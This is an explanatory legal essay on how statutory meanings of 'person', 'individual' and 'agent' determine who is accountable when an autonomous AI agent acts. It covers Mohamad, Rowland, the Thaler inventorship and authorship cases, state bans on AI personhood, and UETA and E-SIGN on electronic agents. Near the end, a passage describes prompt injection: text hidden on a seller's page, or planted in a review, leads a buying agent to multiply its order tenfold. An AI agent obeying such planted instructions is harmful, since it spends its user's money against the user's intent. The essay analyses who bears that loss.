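# How statutory definitions of person and individual shape accountability for autonomous AI agents

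## What statutes mean by person, individual and agent

Laws give rights and duties to a "person", an "individual" or an "agent". Legislators wrote most of those laws when only humans and their organisations could sign a form or move money. An AI agent, an AI system that acts towards a goal without a human approving each step, can now do both, but no court or legislature that has ruled on the matter has made one a person. When an AI agent does something with legal consequences, somebody therefore has to work out whose act it was, and the answer often depends on how a legislature or court has defined one of those three words.

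Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to restock the shelves, and before the owner looks, the agent orders ten times too much, signs the supplier's form and pays. If a human assistant did the same, it would raise familiar questions about authority and mistake. With software, each step raises a question of definition. The parties to a contract must be persons. The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code (2018), requires an electronic signature to be a sound, symbol or process that "a person" executes or adopts "with the intent to sign". If the money comes from a consumer's account, the chance of recovering it depends partly on whether a "person" without authority started the transfer.

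### The Dictionary Act and its two leading cases

Congress's default definitions are in the Dictionary Act, the short statute that opens the U.S. Code's *General Provisions* (2021). In any Act of Congress, "person" and "whoever" include corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies, "as well as individuals", unless the context indicates otherwise. Under the same section's defaults, a mark counts as a signature when the person making it intended it as one.

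The list of persons does not mention computer programs. Because the definition uses the word "include", the list is not strictly closed, and a lawyer could argue that an AI system belongs on it. That argument looks weak, because everything on the list is either a human being or a body that human beings form. A few lines later, Congress did address machines, but it treated them as things people use. It defined a "vehicle" as any carriage or "other artificial contrivance" used, or capable of being used, for transport on land.

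The Dictionary Act does not fully define "individual", and the leading interpretation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The relatives of Azzam Rahim, a naturalised American, sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization, alleging that Authority intelligence officers had arrested, tortured and killed him while he was visiting the West Bank in 1995. They sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes "an individual" liable for torture committed under the authority of a foreign nation. The Court unanimously held that only human beings can be individuals under that Act, so the claim against the organisations failed.

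Justice Sotomayor began with ordinary speech, in which people say "the individual left the room" about a human being and nobody calls an organisation an individual. She then turned to the Dictionary Act, where the phrase "as well as" separates individuals from the artificial bodies listed before them. The torture statute supported the same reading because Congress had used "individual" five times in one sentence, four of them for the victim, and only a human being can be a victim of torture. An earlier draft had said "person", and a House committee changed the word to exclude corporations.

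The relatives also argued that this reading would leave the Act with little practical effect. Victims often know which organisation held them but not the names of the men who did it, and the Court heard that only two plaintiffs had ever recovered money from a human defendant, one of them after the defendant won a state lottery. The justices accepted the concern but ruled against the relatives because Congress had chosen the limit. For AI agents, this part of the judgment may matter more than the Court's analysis of the word's ordinary meaning, because it shows that a court will reject a claim on the basis of a definition even if the injured party has, in practice, nobody else to sue. Congress can still give "individual" a wider meaning, as it did in one provision of the tax code, and a court will infer one where the ordinary meaning would produce an absurd result.

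"Person" is the broader term, and its scope depends on context. Under the Dictionary Act, it includes associations unless the context indicates otherwise. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council* (1993), a council of prisoners asked to sue without prepaying court fees, under a statute open to any "person" unable to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the council was not a "person" under that statute. Justice Souter wrote that "context" means the text around the word and the text of related Acts, not legislative history. The Court set a fairly low bar for "indicates". Another meaning can apply when the default fits badly, even if the default is not absurd and the context does not require a different meaning.

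Souter found four signs of a bad fit:

- The statute assumed that applicants might argue their own cases, which organisations may not do in federal court.
- It spoke of "poverty", a human condition.
- It demanded a sworn affidavit, and a corporation cannot take an oath.
- It offered no way to measure whether an organisation was unable to pay.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought most of the majority's reasoning was about policy. An association can sue, make a sworn statement through an officer and run out of money, and in his view the rest was for Congress to decide.

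Souter reasoned that the threat of a perjury charge is less effective at deterring false affidavits when the applicant is an organisation, because a court can imprison a human being but can only fine a company. His reasoning applies more strongly to software, because a court can neither imprison nor fine a program.

Context can also favour a broad reading, and Souter had to distinguish two older decisions in which it did. In *United States v. A & P Trucking Co.* (1958), the Court held that partnerships could commit a crime that Congress had defined for "whoever" knowingly broke the rules on transporting dangerous goods. Otherwise a carrier could have escaped liability through its choice of business form. In *Wilson v. Omaha Tribe* (1979), for much the same reason, the Court applied to corporations a rule that put the burden of proof on a "white person" in land disputes with Native Americans,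 even though corporations have no race. This reasoning supports treating an AI agent's act as the act of the business that uses it, so that the business cannot escape a duty by handing the work to a program. Someone could also use it to argue that "person" covers the agent itself, but the broad reading in both cases brought in a defendant that a court could fine or bind. A program has no money to pay a fine, and the business is already a person.

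### Why a company is a person and a program is not

Being human cannot be the test for legal personhood, because companies are legal persons too. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) start from the division in most legal systems between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They find that AI systems are objects wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled on their status. The two kinds of subject are human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are, and corporations, which the law makes persons in order to organise obligations among the people behind them.

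Treating a company as a person works because the company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so anyone it harms has a named defendant, usually one with a bank account. One federal terrorism statute that the justices quoted in *Mohamad* ties personhood to property, defining "person" as anyone or anything "capable of holding a legal or beneficial interest in property". The money that the shop's AI agent spends belongs to the shop owner, and broader definitions do not obviously include the agent. Maine's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), in the *Maine Revised Statutes*, ends its definition of "person" with "any other legal or commercial entity", which seems to cover only things that law or commerce has already made entities.

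Some apparent exceptions follow the same pattern. Alexander and colleagues explain that when a legislature makes a river a person, the person is, strictly speaking, an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the government sued the wine only so that the court could decide who should have it, not because anyone thought the casks had done wrong.

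A legislature could still create a new kind of legal person for software. American courts have refused to create one by interpretation, most prominently in the litigation over Stephen Thaler's attempt to name an AI system as an inventor. Scholars disagree about the long run. Alexander and colleagues expect that treating AI as an object will strain the law once people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. In the abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools". They argue that liability must ultimately attach to a human being or a legal person.

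### AI agents, electronic agents and agents at law

Engineers and lawyers use "agent" to mean different things. To an engineer, the shop's software is an AI agent because it pursues a goal without step-by-step approval. It is probably also an *electronic agent* under UETA and E-SIGN, which use the term for a program that acts without review by an individual at the time. The term also covers much simpler programs, and it does not make any program a person.

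Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, agency arises when one person, the principal, and another person, the *agent at law*, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Both must be persons, so the shop's software is not an agent at law under this definition, though lawyers dispute whether courts should apply agency rules to software anyway.

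Agency matters because it is the ordinary way to establish attribution, which means legally treating one person's act as someone else's. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, presents it as the simplest way. But the drafters wrote its conditions for human beings. An agent has actual authority only if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. A human assistant who ordered ten times the usual stock would have trouble showing such a belief, and it is unclear how anyone would apply this test to a program.

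### The responsibility gap

If software is not a person, its act is legally no one's unless a rule attributes it to someone. Even without such a rule, the shop owner might still be liable for careless instructions, and the developer, the company that built the agent, for a defective product, but each would be liable for their own conduct. The difficulty arises when a statute imposes liability for an act that only the software performed.

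Philosophers reached this problem before most lawyers. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, the user is to blame if a candle burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

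This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting and money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters and that nobody could have predicted the wait. He also imagined a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. In his view, nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them justly. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". He allowed that the lift's maker might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings.

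The idea took a while to spread. The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in the Irish Times (2023), called the original paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", though by then it had prompted a lively debate. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, disputes that learning machines create a new problem and reduces it to the older problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that no single one of them seems responsible for it. Recent practice gives that view some support. In an interview for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a human giving a task to an agent that splits it among thousands of subagents, after which no one can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything.

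Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but separating them helps when judging statutes. A legal responsibility gap is best defined as a harm that a human actor would be liable for, but that no one is liable for when an AI agent causes it. The comparison with a human actor excludes pure accidents, for which no one would have been liable anyway. This legal gap and the one Matthias described can each exist without the other. A legislature can close the legal gap by making the owner of the lift pay regardless of fault, and Matthias might still call that unjust. A legal gap can also open where a human had plenty of control, because Congress wrote "individual" or required an intent that no human formed.

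### Three questions for each case

If a statute names an "individual", it covers only human beings under *Mohamad*, so it excludes the deployer (the business that put the agent to work) when the deployer is a company. If it names a "person" or "whoever", it also covers companies unless the context excludes them, as it excluded the prisoners' council in *Rowland*.

Some statutes require a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness that a claimant or prosecutor must prove. If a statute requires none, what happened inside the software hardly matters. If it does require one, the claimant or prosecutor usually has to look for it in people. *A & P Trucking* shows that even a partnership can "knowingly" break a rule, but a partnership has partners and employees who know things.

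Agency law might attribute the software's act to a person, if courts extend it. So might a provision on electronic agents, or a deeming rule, which treats something as true for a stated purpose, such as treating a company as the driver of its car. Attributing the act to a person does not always attribute the mental element too. If the software orders too much stock, a rule can make the order the shop owner's without making it true that the owner meant to buy that much. The supplier may still be able to enforce the contract, but a prosecutor who had to prove intent would need a human being who had it.

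## AI refused the status of individual: the Thaler cases and state statutes

Two federal appeals courts have decided whether an AI system can be an inventor or an author under federal statute, both in cases brought by Stephen Thaler. Thaler is a computer scientist who builds AI systems that he says invent and create on their own. He credited their output to the software, though using his own name would probably have attracted little attention. From 2018, he and his collaborators filed parallel patent applications around the world as test cases.

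Thaler's patent applications described a food or drink container and an emergency light beacon. He attributed both to a system called DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science". American law requires an inventor to submit an oath or declaration, so Thaler signed a substitute for DABUS. According to *Thaler v. Iancu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021), the substitute stated that DABUS was under "legal incapacity" because it was a machine with "no legal personality". Thaler also filed a document assigning all of DABUS's rights as inventor to himself. The two documents are hard to reconcile, because something without legal personality has no rights to assign.

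In May 2019 Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed a system he called the Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as its owner. The Patent Office and the Copyright Office both accepted his statement that no human had contributed, so nobody tested whether the software had worked alone, and the courts had to answer only the legal question.

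### The patent case and the word "individual"

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Stark of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit interpreted the Patent Act's definition of "inventor" and declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of machines. The definition, which Congress added in 2011, covers "the individual" who invented or discovered something, or the individuals who did so jointly. The Act does not define "individual", so the court followed *Mohamad* in taking the word's ordinary meaning to be a human being, then looked for any sign that Congress had meant something else.

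The court found none, and two details of the Act supported the ordinary meaning. Congress referred to the individual as "himself" or "herself" and never as "itself". It also required inventors to declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The court observed that Thaler had made the statement himself and that nothing in the record showed that an AI system can hold beliefs, a question it did not decide.

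Thaler's main textual argument was that the Patent Act allows "whoever" invents something new to obtain a patent, and the Dictionary Act gives that word a broad meaning. The court replied that the same sentence of the Patent Act makes the patent subject to the Act's other conditions, which include the definition of inventor. Thaler also pointed to the infringement section, where "whoever" covers corporations. The court answered that a corporation can infringe a patent but cannot be an inventor under the court's earlier decisions.

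For accountability, this difference in wording may matter more than the result. Congress used the narrow word "individual" for inventors and the broader "whoever" for infringers. If a company's AI agent makes an infringing product, the company falls within "whoever", but *Vidal* does not settle whether the agent's act counts as the company's.

### The copyright case and an undefined "author"

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so no single word could decide the second case. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett went through the provisions that would make little sense if an author could be a machine:

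- The author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine cannot own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to end earlier transfers.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document, and a machine has no legal capacity to sign.
- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
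- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.

Where Congress did mention machines in the Act, it treated them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

Each of these points is weak on its own. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women were recognized as authors of protected books even though the law barred them from owning the copyright. The court conceded this and said that no single provision sets a necessary condition for authorship. Its conclusion rests on all the provisions together, much as Justice Souter's did in *Rowland*. The same method would work for other statutes that leave a key word undefined.

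Corporations are hard to fit into this reasoning because they have no heirs or natural lifespan, yet they count as authors of work they hire people to make. The court answered that Congress wrote only that the employer is "considered the author", so the rights begin with a human creator and pass immediately to the employer. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports Thaler's later reply that another definition in the Act recognises legal entities with American headquarters as authors. This is a fair objection to the court's reading of "considered", but it helps only entities that are already legal persons.

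The D.C. Circuit also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and in 1978 a commission that Congress set up to study the matter reported that a computer was an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. That description fits an AI agent in 2026 poorly, but the court needed it only as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" when it passed the Act in 1976.

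Judge Millett wrote in a discussion of joint authors that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". Her remark in a copyright case does not bind a court applying a fraud statute or a criminal law. But if other courts adopt it, claimants and prosecutors will have to look for the mental element in people.

### The Supreme Court petitions and the British ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either case. It denied the patent petition on 24 April 2023, according to its docket for *Thaler v. Vidal* (2023), and the copyright petition on 2 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026). A denial leaves the lower court's decision standing without endorsing its reasoning. The Court gave the copyright petition somewhat more attention, asking the government to respond after it had waived its right to do so. IPWatchdog reported that the Solicitor General then recast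 the question as one about an image "for which no human author had been identified". This made the case look narrower than Thaler wanted.

Britain's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using the word "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), five justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the deviser must be a human being. The Act requires an applicant to identify "the person or persons" he believes to be the inventor. Thaler had identified no such person, so his applications were treated as withdrawn under the Act. One judge in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss, had thought it enough that Thaler honestly stated his belief that DABUS was the inventor.

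Thaler's second argument bears more directly on responsibility. He said that even if DABUS was not an inventor, he was entitled to patents for what it produced because he owned it. Lord Kitchin rejected this because the Act lists everyone who can receive a patent, and the list includes only human inventors and those who claim through them, so owning the machine was not enough. A court could similarly require a specific rule before holding an owner responsible for harm a machine caused. The analogy is imperfect because an injured person can also rely on general doctrines such as negligence, which have no counterpart in the patent list.

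The ruling was also narrow. Lord Kitchin said the court was not deciding whether machine-made advances ought to be patentable. He added that if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different".

### Patents for people who use AI

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office now treats every AI system, however sophisticated, as a tool like laboratory equipment or a research database. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew guidance from February 2024, which had applied to AI a test that courts use to identify joint inventors. The office reasoned that software cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person.

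Under the guidance, inventorship depends on conception, which the courts define as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention. The person must have had a specific solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must have been clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. Examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor, and the office will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI tool as the only inventor.

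A researcher who asks an AI system for a new container and receives a finished design may therefore have conceived nothing, and on a strict reading nobody can patent the design. In practice, the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so a researcher who does not disclose the software's contribution may well get the patent. Copyright is also available to people who use AI. The D.C. Circuit said that a person who creates, operates or uses AI can be the author of the resulting work, so a commentator in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the practical effect of the human-author rule to be "thin". The court did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office.

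When no human qualifies as an inventor or author, the consequences are modest, because the invention or picture has no owner and others can use it. Liability is different because few people will come forward to accept responsibility for an accident the way they do to claim a patent.

### States that write the exclusion down

Some legislatures have addressed AI personhood without waiting for courts to interpret "person". Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and four laws enacted by September 2026. The newest is Tennessee's Senate Bill 837, which passed in April 2026 by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The table gives the main measures.

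| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars legal personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars legal personhood for AI and various other nonhuman things |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" |
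| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not among the four laws in force by September | Would bar recognition of AI as a person |
| Ohio | In a House committee in spring 2026; not among the four laws in force by September | Would bar AI personhood and say who is responsible for harm |

The early laws were mostly about denying legal rights to nature and animals, and Alexander and Caviola describe AI as almost an afterthought in that campaign. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) traces a Washington bill to a 2024 vote in Everett that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill would deny legal status to AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026.

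Sponsors of the newer bills talk about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Thaddeus Claggett introduced Ohio's bill partly because he believes that only human beings bear the image of God. He also gave News From The States a practical reason, that courts must be clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

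### Whether the exclusion makes anyone answer

A ban on AI personhood does part of what Claggett wants by preventing a company from presenting its AI agent as a separate legal person, probably one with no money, and sending injured people to sue it. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) takes this risk seriously because developers could blame a legally recognised AI and would then have less reason to design and test it carefully. But no American court has recognised an AI as a person, so companies could not do this before the ban either. Alexander and Caviola think the ban's main effect is to stop judges from granting that recognition later.

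Whatever the AI's status, a company can make the simpler argument that nobody there intended or could have foreseen what the software did. Suppose a shop's AI agent publishes false claims about a rival's products. The rival cannot sue the agent, with or without a bare exclusion law. It must still prove that the shop owner was careless, or find a rule that attributes the agent's statement to the owner. If the relevant statute punishes "a person" who publishes such claims, the owner might cite the exclusion and argue that no person published them. That argument ought to fail where the owner put the agent to work for this purpose, but the exclusion itself does not defeat it. California's AB 316, by contrast, addresses the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

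As Alexander and Caviola describe them, the four enacted laws do no more than exclude AI from legal personhood. They leave open whether software may run a corporation, so a company could perhaps be a legal person while AI agents make all its decisions.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would deny every AI system "the status of person or any form of legal personhood" and void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable", as well as any appointment of an AI system as a company director or officer. The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm from the system, even if it was misused. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions causes the harm. This would be an improvement for the shop's rival, because the bill identifies who could be sued.

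The bill leaves unclear who is responsible for some harms and whether fault matters. An "owner" includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. A developer creates the system, and so might be responsible as an owner even without the defect or negligence that the next subsection requires for developer liability. The bill also does not specify how an owner and a user should share the loss. "Responsibility" for any harm sounds like liability without fault, but under another section poor supervision "may constitute negligence", a provision that would be largely unnecessary if owners were liable regardless of fault.

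If the owner is a subsidiary with few assets, the injured person can recover damages from the parent company only by proving one of three things: that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself through layers of companies. If the subsidiary has few assets for ordinary commercial reasons, the injured person could win a judgment but receive no payment.

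Critics of the bans mostly accept the worry about liability. Rost objects that legislators are settling a scientific question permanently, because the laws have no expiry date or mechanism for review. He proposes that the laws lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. Alexander and Caviola add that some scholars see limited legal status as a way to hold advanced AI agents to account, and that a ban rules out this option early. They agree that today's large language models probably should not be legal persons, but would prefer narrower prohibitions, such as on AI voting or human-AI marriage.

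Much of this dispute concerns what an AI system is, but as Baeyaert points out, a legislature can assign liability without deciding whether AI is a person. It can hold an owner liable regardless of fault, or hold an employer-like party liable for another's acts. Ohio could enact the sections on responsibility without the declaration that AI is "nonsentient", and people injured by AI agents would be no worse off.

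## Contracts made by software: the electronic agent in UETA and E-SIGN

American legislatures decided more than twenty-five years ago that software could make a binding contract, without making software a person. The states worked from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers who write statutes for legislatures to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress enacted the federal E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, in June 2000.

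Both statutes removed obstacles to doing business without paper. UETA's drafters cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that had found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques. They left the rest of contract law alone and wrote that UETA was "NOT a general contracting statute". Much of today's uncertainty about AI agents comes from this narrow scope, because a court deciding who pays for a program's mistake soon has to look outside UETA.

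The two statutes overlap, but Congress allowed states to displace E-SIGN's main rules, for purposes of state law, by adopting UETA's official text. UETA is therefore usually the statute to read first. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

### What counts as an electronic agent

UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or similar automated tool "used independently to initiate an action", or to respond to what another party sends or does, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". Congress used almost the same words in E-SIGN, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, but specified that the review must be missing "at the time of the action or response". Software that takes a shop's orders is therefore still an electronic agent under E-SIGN even if the owner looks through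 the day's orders every evening.

Both statutes define "person" by the same list, which runs from "individual, corporation, business trust" to a catch-all for other legal or commercial entities, as Maine's version does. The list does not include electronic agents, and a transaction must be between two or more persons. If a shop's AI agent buys from a wholesaler's AI agent, the parties are the shop owner and the wholesaler. If nobody can trace the buying agent to a person, the wholesaler has nobody to sue for the price.

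In their official comments, the Conference's drafters called the electronic agent a tool. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They assumed that a program would act only within its preset instructions, but foresaw that artificial intelligence might, within the useful life of the Act, produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 law review article about computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and added that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise such abilities.

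That comment gives a user only a weak argument for escaping a bad purchase. The user could argue that if people are responsible for their tools because tools have no volition, they may not be responsible for software that seems to have some. But the drafters were discussing how to bring new programs within the definition, and they did not suggest that users would then no longer be responsible for them. The enacted text also does not require preset programming, and "used independently" describes a modern AI agent better than it describes an inventory program from 1999.

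### Forming the contract and finding the party

Section 14 of UETA rules out the objection that nobody meant to make a particular contract. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, for example one who clicks a button that they are free not to click and have reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Massachusetts General Court copied the section almost unchanged in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

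The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. A shop owner who sets an AI agent to restock the shelves therefore has the intention needed for the contracts it makes, even one he would never have agreed to himself.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". Anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure reliably identified the sender. The rule is nearly circular, and the drafters conceded that it "may appear to state the obvious". They explained that it was meant to prevent anyone from attributing an order to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it.

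Under the comment to the rule, which is more detailed than the rule's text, a person's acts include those of the person's human agents and electronic agent. An emailed purchase order is the buyer's whether the buyer or an authorised employee types the buyer's name on it. An order is also the buyer's if a computer, programmed to reorder when stock information falls within certain limits, sends it with the buyer's name on it.

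Even if the order is attributed to the buyer, the seller may not be able to enforce it. Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on its context, any agreement between the parties and other law. The buyer can therefore accept that the order was legally his and still argue that it is unenforceable, for instance because of fraud.

Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

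### The dispute over "attributable"

On a strong reading, these provisions make users answer for whatever their software does. UETA's introductory note supports this reading by stating that the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. On a weak reading, "attributable" merely restates the question of when users are responsible. The note also supports this reading, because it says attribution is "left to law outside this Act". TinyFish, a company that builds web-browsing agents, makes a sceptical argument about E-SIGN: the whole clause depends on the action being attributable, and Congress never explained what makes it so. E-SIGN's main rules also leave people's other rights and obligations unchanged, apart from requirements of paper, ink and the like.

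The choice of outside law can change the result. Under agency law, an assistant who exceeds his instructions generally binds his employer only if the employer gave the seller reason to think he had authority or approves the purchase afterwards. If a court treats the AI agent purely as a tool, the agent has no authority to exceed, so everything it does is the owner's act. The owner could then be worse off with software than with a careless human assistant.

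There is a reasonable case for holding the owner to the order, because the owner chose the software and could have set a spending limit, while the wholesaler saw only an order. That case was stronger in 1999, when a program that ordered too much had usually received a bad instruction. The developer of an AI agent may be better placed than the owner or the wholesaler to prevent the mistake, but is normally not a party to the contract.

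The dispute hardly matters for routine purchases, because the owner would have to pay on either reading. Cases are harder when the agent departed far from its instructions or somebody else took control of it. The official comments are not enacted law in most states, but courts commonly use them to interpret uniform acts and would need a reason to ignore one that addresses electronic agents directly.

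Some of the outside law is older than either statute, including the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed for non-payment in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

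By the following Monday, a claims adjuster and a claims superintendent also knew what had happened. Another department meanwhile entered the payment into a computer, which automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm did not tell Bockhorst until mid-November that he was uninsured.

Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only if it gives the right up intentionally and knows the relevant facts. State Farm argued that nobody had made such a choice and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable product of a computer. Judge Murrah disagreed, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." He attributed its employees' combined knowledge to the company and treated the issuing of the policy as intentional.

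The court thus attributed intent as well as an act to the company, finding that it had intentionally given up a right although, as far as the opinion shows, no employee had decided to do so. That finding would help a supplier trying to enforce an AI agent's order. But the court traced the computer's mistake to employees who had left out information, and reasoned that a computer follows only the information and directions that people supply. An AI agent can misread a clear instruction without any comparable human error. A court could extend *Bockhorst* by reasoning that a business that lets a machine issue binding documents accepts the risk of what the machine issues, but Judge Murrah did not have to go that far.

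### An order for 1,000 units instead of 100

Suppose the shop owner wants 100 units at $20 each, but the AI agent orders 1,000 from the wholesaler's website. The bill is $20,000 instead of $2,000. Section 10 of UETA has rules for changes and errors in transmission between the parties, but whether the owner owes the full amount depends largely on the general law of mistake.

If the owner mistyped the instruction and told the agent to buy 1,000 units, the software did what he asked, so the order is his and he probably owes the full $20,000. The law of mistake offers a narrow exception. In general, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and seriously affect the bargain, and the owner must not have borne the risk of it. He must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A wholesaler who had sold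 the shop 100 units every month for years might have had reason to know that an order for 1,000 was a mistake.

If the owner typed 100 and the agent misread it, the result is probably the same. The Conference's drafters considered a very similar case, in which a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's own system turns it into 1,000. They called this a "change" and distinguished it from an error, in which the buyer types the wrong number. It is doubtful that an AI agent's misreading is a change in transmission, since it happens between the owner and his own software before anything reaches the wholesaler. The classification matters little, because unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure, a court would apply the law of mistake and any relevant terms of their contract. The owner would have difficulty showing that he did not bear the risk of a tool he had chosen.

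An agreed security procedure could let the shop owner cancel a mistaken order. Suppose he and the wholesaler had agreed that the wholesaler would query any order above 500 units and the shop would check the query against its stock target. If the wholesaler shipped without asking, and asking would have exposed the mistake, the owner could cancel as long as he had kept to his side of the agreement. If the wholesaler did ask and the shop's software ignored the query, he could not use this rule. The drafters wanted the loss to fall on whoever could most easily have avoided it.

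The owner may have a defense if the wholesaler manipulated his agent. For example, the wholesaler's page might contain text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI agents to multiply their orders by ten, a technique called prompt injection. The order still came from the owner's electronic agent, so section 9 alone might not release him. But he could rely on fraud, or on the rule about mistakes that the other party caused. The wholesaler might answer that it deceived nobody because no human read the hidden text. That answer ought to fail, because if the wholesaler treats the agent's agreement as the owner's, it must also accept that deceiving the agent deceived the owner.

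The owner's position is worse if a stranger planted the text, perhaps in a product review, and the wholesaler knew nothing about it. The owner would then have to argue that the order was the stranger's act. The drafters expected some buyers to blame hackers, and suggested that a security procedure might rebut the claim by showing that the order came from the buyer's business. Here the order came from the shop's own system with the right credentials, so that evidence would count against the owner even though his account was true.

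The outcome can also depend on who places the order. Suppose the wholesaler's site accepts orders at once, with no confirmation screen and no way to correct a mistake. If the owner himself types 1,000 by accident, section 10 allows him to cancel. To do so, he must promptly tell the wholesaler about the error and that he did not intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The wholesaler cannot exclude this right in its terms of sale.

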